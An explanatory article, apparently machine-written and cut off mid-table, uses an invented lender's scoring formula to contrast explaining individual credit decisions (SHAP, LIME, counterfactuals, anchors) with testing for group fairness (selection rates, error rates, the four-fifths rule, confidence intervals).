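# Explaining a Model's Recommendation and Showing That It Is Fair

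## Asking why a decision was made and asking whether the system is fair

Lenders, hospitals and courts use software that scores people. A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Other scores estimate a patient's risk of serious illness or a defendant's risk of rearrest. Often the software only recommends a decision, and a loan officer, doctor or judge follows or overrides the recommendation. Researchers call this decision support.

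Someone who receives a bad score will probably want to know why. The answer is an explanation, an account of which inputs or steps led the system to that recommendation. A regulator is more likely to ask whether the system treats men and women, or people of different races, fairly. Answering that requires fairness evidence, which consists of measurements of how the system treats groups or matched individuals, judged by a stated standard.

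Writers on the subject often treat the two questions as one. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) collected claims from 175 articles and found that some authors treat explanation as a precondition of fairness and others treat it as sufficient. One review they quote describes explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness in ML models". The example of a small, invented lender shows why that can't be right as stated.

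### The lender

The lender scores every applicant with one formula:

score = 50 + 0.5 × (income − 60) + 1 × (years of credit history − 10)

Income is in thousands of dollars a year. The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more, and to keep the example simple, its loan officers always follow the score. Sex is not an input.

One woman applies with an income of 52 and 8 years of credit history. Her income lowers her score by 4 points and her short history lowers it by 2, so she scores 44 and the lender refuses her. This is a complete explanation that the lender can give her, because nothing else went into the score.

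Over the same period 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied. The lender approved 600 of the men and 390 of the women. Neither the applicant nor the loan officer could have worked out those numbers from the explanation of her refusal.

### Protected attributes and proxies

Sex is a protected attribute, which means that law or ethics restricts treating people unequally because of it. For credit in the United States, the protected attributes also include race, colour, religion, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of one's rights under consumer credit law. Leaving sex out of the formula is realistic, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lets a scoring system use only one protected attribute, age. The system must be statistically sound and must not count old age against an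 applicant.

So how does a formula with no term for sex approve so many more men? Income does part of the work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings were $1,204 in 2025* (2026), women in full-time work had median earnings of $1,089 a week and men $1,326. Over 52 weeks that comes to roughly $57,000 and $69,000. Give both of these median earners ten years of credit history and put them through the lender's formula: the woman scores about 48 and the man about 54. He gets the loan and she does not. (These are medians for full-time workers in general, and people who apply for loans may differ, so the sum shows only the direction of the effect.)

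Income is a proxy here, meaning a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper by a researcher at the lender Upstart, uses the term "proxy capacity" for the extent to which one could recreate the protected attribute from the input. Income has a modest proxy capacity for sex, since plenty of women earn more than the median man, while a degree from a women's college has a very high one. Sharma also mentions length of credit history as a possible proxy for age, so the other input in this example may be a proxy too.

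An overall correlation is a poor guide to whether an input reveals a person's group. Suppose an input is 1 for a handful of women and 0 for everyone else. Its correlation with sex is weak, but everyone with a value of 1 is a woman, and a flexible model can learn to treat those women differently. Sharma's test therefore finds the most revealing range of values in an input and compares the group's share of people in that range with a threshold.

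A fixed threshold makes proxies for small groups harder to flag than proxies for large ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person in the range belongs to the group equal the group's odds in the whole population multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times likelier members are than non-members to fall in the range. Suppose a lender flags any range in which at least 95% of people belong to the group. If the group makes up half of all applicants, members must be at least 19 times likelier than non-members to fall in the range. If it makes up 3%, they must be about 614 times likelier, so the lender would almost never flag proxies for small minorities. Sharma proposes keeping the required strength of evidence constant and letting the threshold vary with the group's size.

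A combination of inputs can also reveal a protected attribute when no single input does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives names on a CV as an example of a single revealing input and browsing history as an example of a revealing combination. This is why researchers have little faith in "fairness through unawareness", the policy of only deleting the protected attribute. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, describes a lending algorithm that doesn't use race but rejects people for having attended a particular high school.

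Deleting the proxies as well can make decisions less accurate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) follows the account of the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who point out that the inputs that reveal group membership are often relevant to the decision too. Income, for example, helps predict whether a person can keep up repayments, so a lender that dropped it would probably make more mistakes about everybody.

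Finding a proxy therefore does not show whether the lender is unfair. The gap between 600 and 390 might reflect a real difference in how many applicants could repay, or half a point per thousand dollars might give income far more weight than it should. To tell which, one would need to know who repaid, and the formula does not contain that information.

### What it takes to answer each question

To explain the refusal, the lender needs only the formula and the applicant's record. If the lender had applied the same formula to a different pool of people and approved 500 men and 500 women, the woman with an income of 52 would have received the same explanation.

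An auditor who had never seen the formula could compute the approval rates from a list of decisions that included each applicant's sex, and a quite different formula could have produced the same 600 and 390. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which deals with software that screens job applicants, sets out the same contrast in a table. Group metrics connect to a legal standard but give no result for an individual decision and do not show which factors were responsible, while tools that explain single decisions show the factors but have no tie to a legal standard.

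The data for a fairness test can be hard to get. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the US bank regulator's manual for examiners, says that a lender generally may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions include monitoring that the law requires and tests that a lender runs on itself. Lenders therefore usually estimate the probability that each person belongs to a group, for instance by inferring race from surname and address. Sharma notes that such estimates pull a group's apparent share in any range of values towards its average, which makes proxies look weaker than they are. Many real lenders lack the clean count of men and women that the invented lender has.

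The other difficulty is that many measures of fairness depend on which applicants would repay a loan, and a lender learns this only about the people it approves. It never finds out whether the 400 men and 610 women it refused would have repaid.

Different people also tend to ask the two questions. An applicant wants to know about her own case, and so does the loan officer who must decide whether to override the score. Regulators, courts and a lender's own compliance staff have to think about everyone who applied. Some people need both kinds of answer. A developer does, and so may a refused applicant who suspects that women in general do badly at this lender, though she can't check this from her own refusal letter. Deck and colleagues ask authors who claim that explanation helps fairness to specify the method, the kind of fairness and the person who benefits, because many of the claims they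 collected are vague about these.

### Warranted trust and felt trust

People often defend both explanations and fairness tests by saying they build trust. Whether that trust is a good thing depends on what produces it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that people always trust a system to do something in particular. They call this commitment a contract, and one of their examples is "I trust you to not discriminate based on race." A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it.

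Trust is warranted, on their definition, when the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. If the system became worse at keeping the contract, warranted trust would drop. A loan officer who trusts the score because the screen looks professional would trust it just as much if someone ruined the formula, so the trust is unwarranted. It might still do no harm if the formula happens to be good, but that would be luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for this case when it notes that trust can be appropriate, in the sense of fitting the system, without being warranted.

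Felt trust is the attitude a person reports. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, warn that it may not match how trustworthy a system is. Felt trust also differs from reliance, which is what people do with a recommendation. An officer with forty files to clear by the evening may follow a score she doesn't trust. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give time pressure as one reason why people's behaviour can differ from their attitude.

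Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two routes to warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning, and requires the user to understand the true process and find that it matches a prior idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour under evaluation. Explanations mostly support intrinsic trust, and fairness tests support extrinsic trust. An officer who reads the lender's formula can rightly trust it not to take sex as an input. Trusting it to approve men and women at similar rates is trust in a different contract, which the formula alone does not warrant.

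*Trust in AI* (2022) goes further and argues that understanding how a model works is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while observing its behaviour is both. This seems about right for claims about groups, but it fits the individual applicant less well. Suppose the woman's income is 64 but somebody typed 52. An excellent record over thousands of cases would not reveal the error, but an explanation that names her income as the main problem would help her find it. With the correct figure, she scores exactly 50 and gets the loan.

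A faithful explanation warrants trust that the factors it cites decided this particular case. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually drove the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. The lender can explain its decisions faithfully with little effort because its formula is so short, but lenders with complicated models can't do this so easily. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, lists what explanations can offer a credit applicant: understanding, grounds for contesting the decision, and recourse, meaning knowledge of what to change before applying again.

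Fairness evidence warrants trust that a measured disparity lies within a stated limit, for the population and period tested. If the lender had promised to keep women's approval rate within five percentage points of men's, the actual gap of 21 points would warrant distrust. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the value of such a test depends on whether the data represent the people the system will be used on, whether those people change over time, and whether the metric captures the contract. If the lender started advertising to recent graduates, who have short credit histories, last year's figures would be weak evidence about this year's applicants.

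Neither kind of evidence shows that refusing this woman was right. Górski makes this point about explanation by comparing models with judges. Nobody expects a judge to describe which neurons fired while she was deciding the case. The parties want a justification, an argument from the facts and the law to the result, and a list of weights is not one. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) similarly distinguishes explaining a decision, which means identifying the main factors behind it, from justifying it, which also means showing why it is right and just. The woman knows that she lost 4 points for her income, but this does not establish whether an income of 52 is a good reason to refuse her this loan.

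Evidence that the system is fair also does not show whether the lender was right to refuse her. Even if the lender had approved equal numbers of men and women, it might still have wrongly refused her.

### Fair procedure, fair outcomes and adequate information

"Fair" itself covers several things, and psychologists who study how people react to decisions at work and in court have useful names for them. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, apply the scheme of the psychologist Jason Colquitt to automated decisions, including loans. Procedural fairness concerns the process and logic behind a decision. Distributive fairness concerns who ends up with the good and bad outcomes, and whether they deserve them. Informational fairness concerns the account that people receive, and whether it is candid, thorough and suited to their needs. (The scheme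 also has an interactional part, about treating people with dignity and respect.)

The invented lender does well on information. Its procedure is at least defensible because it applies the same formula to everyone, though an applicant could reasonably object to counting years of credit history at all. The fairness of its outcomes is more doubtful.

An explanation most directly affects how well informed people are. It affects their judgment of the procedure indirectly, because they have to know what the procedure was before they can judge it. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) asked people to rate statements, including one that the person was told enough to decide whether the procedures were fair. The refused woman could agree completely with that statement and still judge the procedure unfair.

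An explanation gives the least evidence about outcomes, since a refusal letter reports only one of them. People may not separate the fairness of a procedure from the fairness of its outcomes. Binns and colleagues cite research on human decision-makers in which people who thought a procedure was just were also more likely to think its outcomes were just. If an applicant inferred that this lender gives women an equal chance because it uses one formula for everybody, she would have no evidence for her conclusion. Schoeffer and colleagues measure distributive fairness by comparing error rates between groups, and they stress that keeping sensitive information out of a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for distributive fairness.

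## How a recommendation is explained

The invented lender's formula is short enough to read. Many real scoring models consist of hundreds of decision trees or thousands of neural network weights, and nobody can follow a case through them by eye. Researchers have developed methods that explain one recommendation at a time, mostly by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. The methods support different claims, so two of them can explain the same refusal differently and both be correct.

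### Models that people can read

Point scores and short rule lists are the plainest readable models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of each from criminal justice. Her rule list predicts arrest within two years for anyone who fits one of three rules:

- aged 18 to 20 and male
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
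- more than three prior offences

The rule list predicts no arrest for everybody else. It is simple enough that a person could have written it, but an algorithm found it by searching for the list with the lowest sum of its error rate and a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, another rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

The point score predicts the risk of arrest within three years of release. A 22-year-old with three earlier arrests, none for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for having at least two arrests and one for being under 25. The total of two points corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. A 42-year-old with the same record gets one point for the arrests but loses one for age, for a total of zero and a risk of 26.9%.

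Readable models can be more flexible than this. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input and lets that contribution follow a curve. For example, income could count for a lot up to 40 and for little after that. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) names the explainable boosting machine as one of two promising recent models for lenders.

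Someone who has a readable model can claim to know exactly how it produced an output, and can work out what output anyone else would get. This knowledge is only about the model. For example, the point score subtracts a point at age 40, but this does not mean that turning 40 makes people law-abiding.

### Dividing up the score: SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, probably the best-known feature attribution method. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP calculates these numbers using Lloyd Shapley's work in game theory on how players should divide what they win together. It treats the inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between a person's score and a baseline score.

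In words: start with none of the inputs known, reveal them one at a time, and note how far each one moves the expected output. Do this for every possible order and average the results. In symbols, the contribution of input i is

φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that excludes i (including the empty set), |S| is its size, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The factorial fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

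The refused applicant has an income of 52 and 8 years of credit history. If the average applicant has an income of 60 and 10 years of history, and the two inputs are independent, the expected score is 50 before either input is known. It becomes 46 when only her income is known, 48 when only her history is known, and 44 when both are known. Income lowers the score by 4 whether it comes first (50 to 46) or second (48 to 44), and history lowers it by 2 either way. So income contributes −4 and history −2, which together account for the 6-point gap between the expected score and hers. When the formula is linear and the inputs are independent, each contribution can be calculated more quickly as the weight times the input minus its average, which gives 0.5 × (52 − 60) = −4 for income and 1 × (8 − 10) = −2 for history.

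Averaging over orders matters when inputs interact. If the lender took off 3 extra points whenever income and history were both below average, the applicant would score 41. Income would then lower the score by 4 points if it came first and 7 if it came second, an average of 5.5. History would lower it by an average of 3.5, because averaging splits the extra penalty equally between the two inputs.

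Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's share does not fall when the model changes so that the input matters more. They assume a definition of an absent input, however, and several definitions are defensible.

The explanation depends on the choice of baseline. The applicant may care more about how she differs from the people who got loans. Suppose approved applicants have an average income of 62 and an average of 16 years of history, for a score of 57. She scores 13 points lower, with income now contributing −5 and history −8. Her main problem is now history rather than income, although the lender's formula and her record are the same.

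When inputs are correlated, one must also decide whether to account for the correlation. If people with short histories also tend to earn less, then learning that she has 8 years of history lowers her expected income. Suppose expected income falls by $2,000 for each missing year of history, and expected history falls by an eighth of a year for each missing $1,000 of income. Knowing only her history then gives an expected score of 46, knowing only her income gives 45, and the contributions are −3.5 for income and −2.5 for history. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in this conditional way but treat independence as an optional simplification, which many programs adopt. The simplified version stays closer to the formula, but it runs the model on combinations of inputs that hardly any real person has. The conditional version uses realistic combinations, but it can give credit to an input that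 the formula never uses if that input is correlated with one it does use.

A user of SHAP can therefore claim something like "compared with the average applicant, and treating the inputs as independent, income accounts for 4 of the 6 missing points", but the claim is incomplete without the comparison and the assumption of independence.

### Fitting a simple model nearby: LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents a different method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The program makes many altered copies of the case and runs them through the model. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−distance²/σ²), and fits a short linear formula to the weighted results. This formula, called the local surrogate, is the explanation.

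For the lender, with the inputs in their ordinary units, LIME would recover slopes of 0.5 per thousand dollars of income and 1 per year of history. History now looks twice as important as income, whereas SHAP with the average baseline made income look twice as important as history. Both are right, because a slope is the effect of one more unit, while a contribution also depends on how far the person is from the baseline. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) converts LIME's slopes into contributions by multiplying each by the person's distance from the average, which here gives −4 for income and −2 for history, the same as SHAP.

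LIME's explanation depends on a choice that is easy to overlook, the width of the neighbourhood, σ. Suppose the lender gave no further credit for income above 60. Copies of the applicant with incomes between 48 and 56 would yield a slope of 0.5, but copies with incomes up to 100 would yield a much flatter line, and income would seem to matter less. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies. The user can then claim that the model behaves roughly like this line for people similar to the applicant, and cite the fit as evidence.

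LIME's explanations can be very useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision. The refused applicant has two simple ones. With an income of 64 she would have scored 50 + 2 − 2 = 50, and with 14 years of history she would have scored 50 − 4 + 4 = 50. Either change would have gotten her the loan, as would smaller changes to both, such as an income of 58 and 11 years of history.

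*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which made the method popular, uses the smallest change that reaches the target. This requires a way to compare changes in different units. If only the raw numbers are compared, a change of 6 years is smaller than a change of 12 thousand dollars because 6 is less than 12, so the nearest counterfactual is 14 years of history. Wachter and colleagues prefer to divide each change by the input's typical spread. If that spread is 12 thousand dollars for income and 3 years for history, the changes become 1 and 2, and the nearest counterfactual is an income of 64 thousand dollars.

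They demonstrate the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, and the network placed this student below average. With unscaled distances, the change needed for an average prediction included a grade average of 5.3, which is absurd. After scaling, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.5. (Both answers also changed the student's race from black to white, so the network was using race.)

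The nearest change may be one that a person can't make. For example, an applicant can't add six years of credit history by next month. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report that much of the technical literature on recourse is about which changes count as actionable. Wachter and colleagues' method also holds all other inputs constant, but in practice they change over time. If the applicant waits two years, her credit history will reach 10 years and an income of 60 will be enough, provided the lender still uses the same formula.

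A counterfactual shows only that a particular change to the case would have changed the recommendation, which anyone with access to the model can check by running the altered case. It doesn't show how much weight the model gave each factor or how many other changes would also have altered the recommendation.

### Rules that are enough on their own

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) asked the opposite of the counterfactual question: what would keep the decision the same? An anchor is a rule that fits the case and nearly guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. For the refused applicant, "income at most 52 and history at most 13 years" is an anchor because anyone who meets it can score at most 49.

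To find such a rule, the program starts with an empty one and adds conditions. For each candidate, it draws cases that satisfy the rule and measures the share for which the model gives the same output. This is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues require 95%. Among the rules that pass, the program selects the one with the widest coverage, the share of all cases it applies to. In the researchers' loan data, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan.

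An anchor's precision depends on the cases the program draws. If the lender refuses 96% of applicants with incomes up to 52, "income at most 52" is an anchor by itself, but it might not be among older applicants with long histories. The Alan Turing Institute notes that the method must divide continuous inputs into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it sometimes finds no suitable rule. Anchors for cases close to a cut-off have many conditions and cover almost nobody. Ribeiro and colleagues show one with nine conditions for a man to whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000.

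They prefer rules because people can see where a rule applies. They asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases or answer "I don't know". On data about released prisoners, students who had seen two LIME explanations were right in 72.9% of the cases they answered, against 95.8% with two anchors and 83.1% with no explanation. The LIME group also answered more often than the anchor group, which suggests that they were applying local linear explanations to cases too far from the ones explained. On the income data, the two methods were about level after two explanations (89.9% for LIME and 87.4% for anchors), so this small study doesn't show that anchors are always better.

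### Similar cases

The lender could also explain the refusal by showing the applicant other people's cases, such as somebody with an income of 52 and 9 years of history who was also refused, and somebody with an income of 64 and 8 years of history who got the loan. A nearest-neighbour model decides by looking up the most similar past cases, so those cases are the reasons for its decision. The lender's model uses a formula instead, so the cases only illustrate the decision, and whoever defines "similar" can change the impression they give.

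Some newer models for tables of data read a set of labelled example rows each time they make a prediction. *TICDA* (2026) traces a prediction back to the rows that influenced it and tests the result by removing rows. Its faithfulness scores on two such models were 0.79 and 0.67, the second-best and best among the methods compared. It was also good at finding mislabelled rows. A user can then claim that the prediction relied on particular past cases, and someone can check whether the records of those cases are correct.

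### Using an explanation to contest a refusal

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that an explanation can reveal an error in a model without giving a rejected applicant grounds to demand that the lender reverse its decision. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. Together with her intuition that it should not, this shows that the model is wrong somewhere among applications similar to hers, but her own refusal may still be correct. Freiesleben et al. reach similar conclusions about counterfactuals and anchors.

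They accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversal: equally good models that give her different results, a wrong value in her record, and overlooked information that would outweigh the rest. An explanation can help her find a wrong value, such as an income of 64 typed as 52, if it includes what the lender had on file. A counterfactual like "you needed 64" might only puzzle her, since her income is 64. Huang and Grote also find single counterfactuals a poor tool for detecting errors, and propose letting people test a limited number of their own changes on the model.

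### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful to the model. One can check this for the lender's model by reading its formula, but checking it for a black box requires a test.

The usual test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model is to remove inputs and see how the output changes. If the applicant's income is reset to the average of 60, her score rises from 44 to 48, as income's contribution of −4 predicts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction when the top-ranked inputs are removed, from sufficiency, the drop when only those inputs are kept. It also warns that the several measures of faithfulness in use aren't equivalent. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a common score, ranging from −1 to 1, that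 compares attributions with the changes in output.

Selbæk and Hammer instead tried to rebuild the model's predictions by adding up the effects an explanation reports. On 13 real data sets, SHAP reproduced the predictions best, with an R² of 0.798 (1 would be perfect), and LIME worst, with 0.540. Rescaling LIME's effects raised its R² to 0.762, so much of its deficit was due to scale. On artificial data with independent inputs, SHAP did very slightly worse than partial dependence, a simpler method that plots the average prediction as one input varies. Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose and found that the damaged ones got better scores on some popular quality measures.

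A stricter test is to plant a known rule and check whether the explanation matches it. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a variant to test explanations written by language models. It stops a diabetes classifier from using glucose, then checks whether the explanation still relies on glucose.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026) combined planting and removal in a benchmark. Katakam, who works at the consumer finance company Credit Karma, generated three kinds of artificial data with 5,000 cases and 20 inputs each. Only five or six inputs determined the answer, through a weighted sum, curves and squares, or mostly products of pairs, depending on the kind of data. Katakam trained a neural network on each data set, repeated everything four times with fresh data, and measured how well each method's ranking of the inputs agreed with the planted rule.

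The second part used real data on incomes and credit card defaults, where nobody knows the right answer. Katakam replaced the top-ranked inputs with their averages, retrained the network and recorded how fast accuracy fell. A faster fall gave a lower score and meant the method had found inputs the network needed.

| Method | Weighted sum | Curves | Products | Income data | Credit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
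| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

(Higher is better in the first three columns and lower in the last two. The last two methods and AGOP-IxG all start from the network's sensitivity to small changes in each input.)

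No method was best in all settings. LIME did well when the planted rule was a weighted sum, which is the form LIME fits, and badly when the rule combined inputs in pairs. AGOP-IxG, which Katakam proposed, scored best on this measure in all three artificial tasks but worst on the income data. The differences between methods on real data are tiny, though, and Katakam concludes that the five methods find comparably important inputs there.

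Both halves of this evaluation call for caution. The planted rule describes the data, but the network may have learned something else. It fitted its noisy training data perfectly, so it must have memorised some of the noise, possibly using irrelevant inputs. An attribution that correctly reported those inputs would score lower. Katakam acknowledges this problem for cases the network got wrong and excludes them, but it could also affect cases the network got right. In the removal test, accuracy on the income data rose slightly after Katakam removed the top 5 to 10% of inputs, probably because the retrained network switched to correlated ones. Katakam also tested only one type of network, so the ranking may not hold for the tree-based models that are common with tabular data.

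### Should high-stakes models be readable?

Rudin would avoid these problems by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched a model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. It may even match the model's outputs using different features, for instance race when the model uses age and criminal record.

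This is a strong argument against surrogates for a whole model. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which can be entirely true about one case without describing most of the model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a separate reason, which is that the smallest change differs from person to person and facts outside the database may matter.

Her other main claim is that there is usually no trade-off between accuracy and readability for tabular data with meaningful inputs. The three-rule list was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, as COMPAS, a proprietary rearrest score with more than 130 inputs. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error.

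Recent comparisons mostly support her, with some exceptions. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and a leading black box 0.8439, which is no practical difference. Selbæk and Hammer found a larger gap. Their black boxes ranked a positive case above a negative one 91.7% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% for a readable additive model. The additive model misses interactions between inputs, and the difference could matter in a hospital that sees many thousands of patients. Ribeiro and colleagues say that almost no readable rule-based system is suitable for images or free text.

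Finding a good readable model also takes work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, so a lender would have to try several. Methods that search for very short models took much longer to train. Rudin thinks this is worth the effort when a flawed model could keep someone in prison. She suggests that organisations should at least have to report how accurate a readable alternative would be, which seems a modest request because the gaps in accuracy are often small.

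People can also misread a readable model. Billa and colleagues measured readability by features such as the size of a tree, which doesn't show whether anyone understood the result. A judge reading Rudin's rule list might conclude from the first rule that younger people are always at higher risk. But a 19-year-old woman with two prior offences fits none of the rules, so the list predicts no arrest, while a 22-year-old woman with the same record fits the second rule, so it predicts arrest.

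## How a system is tested for unfair treatment of groups

A fairness test starts from a list of decisions. For the invented lender, the list covers 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Suppose for now that the tester also knows who would repay a loan, including the people the lender refused:

| | Men approved | Men refused | Women approved | Women refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 560 | 140 | 371 | 329 |
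| Would not repay | 40 | 260 | 19 | 281 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 390 | 610 |

In each group 700 people would repay, so a difference in repayment can't account for the gap in approvals.

### The main measures

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. It is 60% for men and 39% for women, a gap of 21 percentage points. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, 0.39 / 0.60 = 0.65. A system that selects both groups at the same rate satisfies demographic parity, also called statistical parity.

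Unlike the selection rate, the true positive rate counts only people who would repay. It is the share of them who get a loan, which is 560 / 700 = 0.80 for men and 371 / 700 = 0.53 for women. Researchers call equal true positive rates "equal opportunity". A stricter standard, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates, but here 13% of men who would not repay get a loan, compared with 6% of such women. In criminal justice, "positive" usually means high risk, so a false positive there harms the person assessed.

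Another measure is the share of approved applicants who repay, which is 560 / 600 = 93% for men and 371 / 390 = 95% for women. Predictive parity means that these shares are equal, and the lender comes close to it. But the measure leaves out the 329 women who would have repaid but were refused loans. If a lender approved only its ten safest female applicants, the share of approved women who repay would probably be even higher. The slightly higher figure for women may even be a sign that the lender holds them to a stricter standard.

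The right measure of fairness depends on the decision. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers statistical parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend. She also stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so a score can meet a statistical criterion and still do unjustified harm, depending on how people use it.

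### The four-fifths rule

The best-known cut-off for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies wrote for hiring. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) now considers the Guidelines to rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. Researchers also apply the cut-off outside hiring. For a lending experiment in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) used 80% as the threshold for telling participants that a model had low demographic parity.

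The lender's ratio of 0.65 clearly fails the test. But the rule is crude, partly because the result depends on whether the tester counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approved 98% of men and 90% of women would pass with a ratio of 0.92, even though it refused women five times as often as men.

A lender can also pass the test without assessing women any more accurately. Suppose the lender approved 90 of the refused women at random. Women's selection rate would rise to 48% and the ratio to exactly 0.80. About 49 of the 90 would repay and 41 would default. Among applicants who would repay, women would still be less likely than men to get a loan (60% against 80%).

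### How much could be chance?

Last year's applicants are a sample of the people the lender might have dealt with, so some gap could arise by luck. For selection rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, a 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

For the lender this gives 21 points plus or minus 4.3, or about 17 to 25 points. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. If only 30 men and 30 women had applied, and the lender had approved 18 of the men and 12 of the women, the gap would be almost the same, at 20 points, and the impact ratio of 0.67 would fail the four-fifths rule. But the interval would run from −5 to 45 points, so the figures would be consistent both with a lender that slightly favours women and with one that approves them far less often than men.

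With very large samples, a real gap can pass the ratio test. If a lender approved 50% of 100,000 men and 48% of 100,000 women, the difference would almost certainly not be due to chance, but the ratio of the two rates, 0.96, would pass easily. A tester should therefore report both the size of a gap and its confidence interval.

Measures that depend on repayment use only part of the data, so their intervals are often wider. The invented lender's 27-point gap in true positive rates has an interval of about 22 to 32 points. The 2-point gap in repayment among approved applicants has an interval of about −1 to 5 points, so the true gap could easily be zero.

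Small subgroups are hard to test accurately because, at the lender's approval rates, a tester needs around 730 people in each group to measure a gap to within 5 points either way. If women over 65 made up 3% of all applicants, there would be only 60 of them. Frequent monitoring has the same problem. The lender gets about 83 men and 83 women a month, so each month's gap is uncertain by about 15 points either way. Pooling several years of data would help, but it could also hide a recent change in the formula or in who applies.

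### Why the measures conflict

A system generally cannot satisfy all of the measures at once when the groups have different base rates, meaning that a different share of each group would repay.

Suppose another lender scores each applicant either high or low. In each of two groups, A and B, 80% of people with a high score repay, and 20% of people with a low score do. The score is therefore calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same repayment rate in either group. The lender approves everybody with a high score.

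| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score (would repay) | 500 (400) | 200 (160) |
| Low score (would repay) | 500 (100) | 800 (160) |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 320 = 50% |
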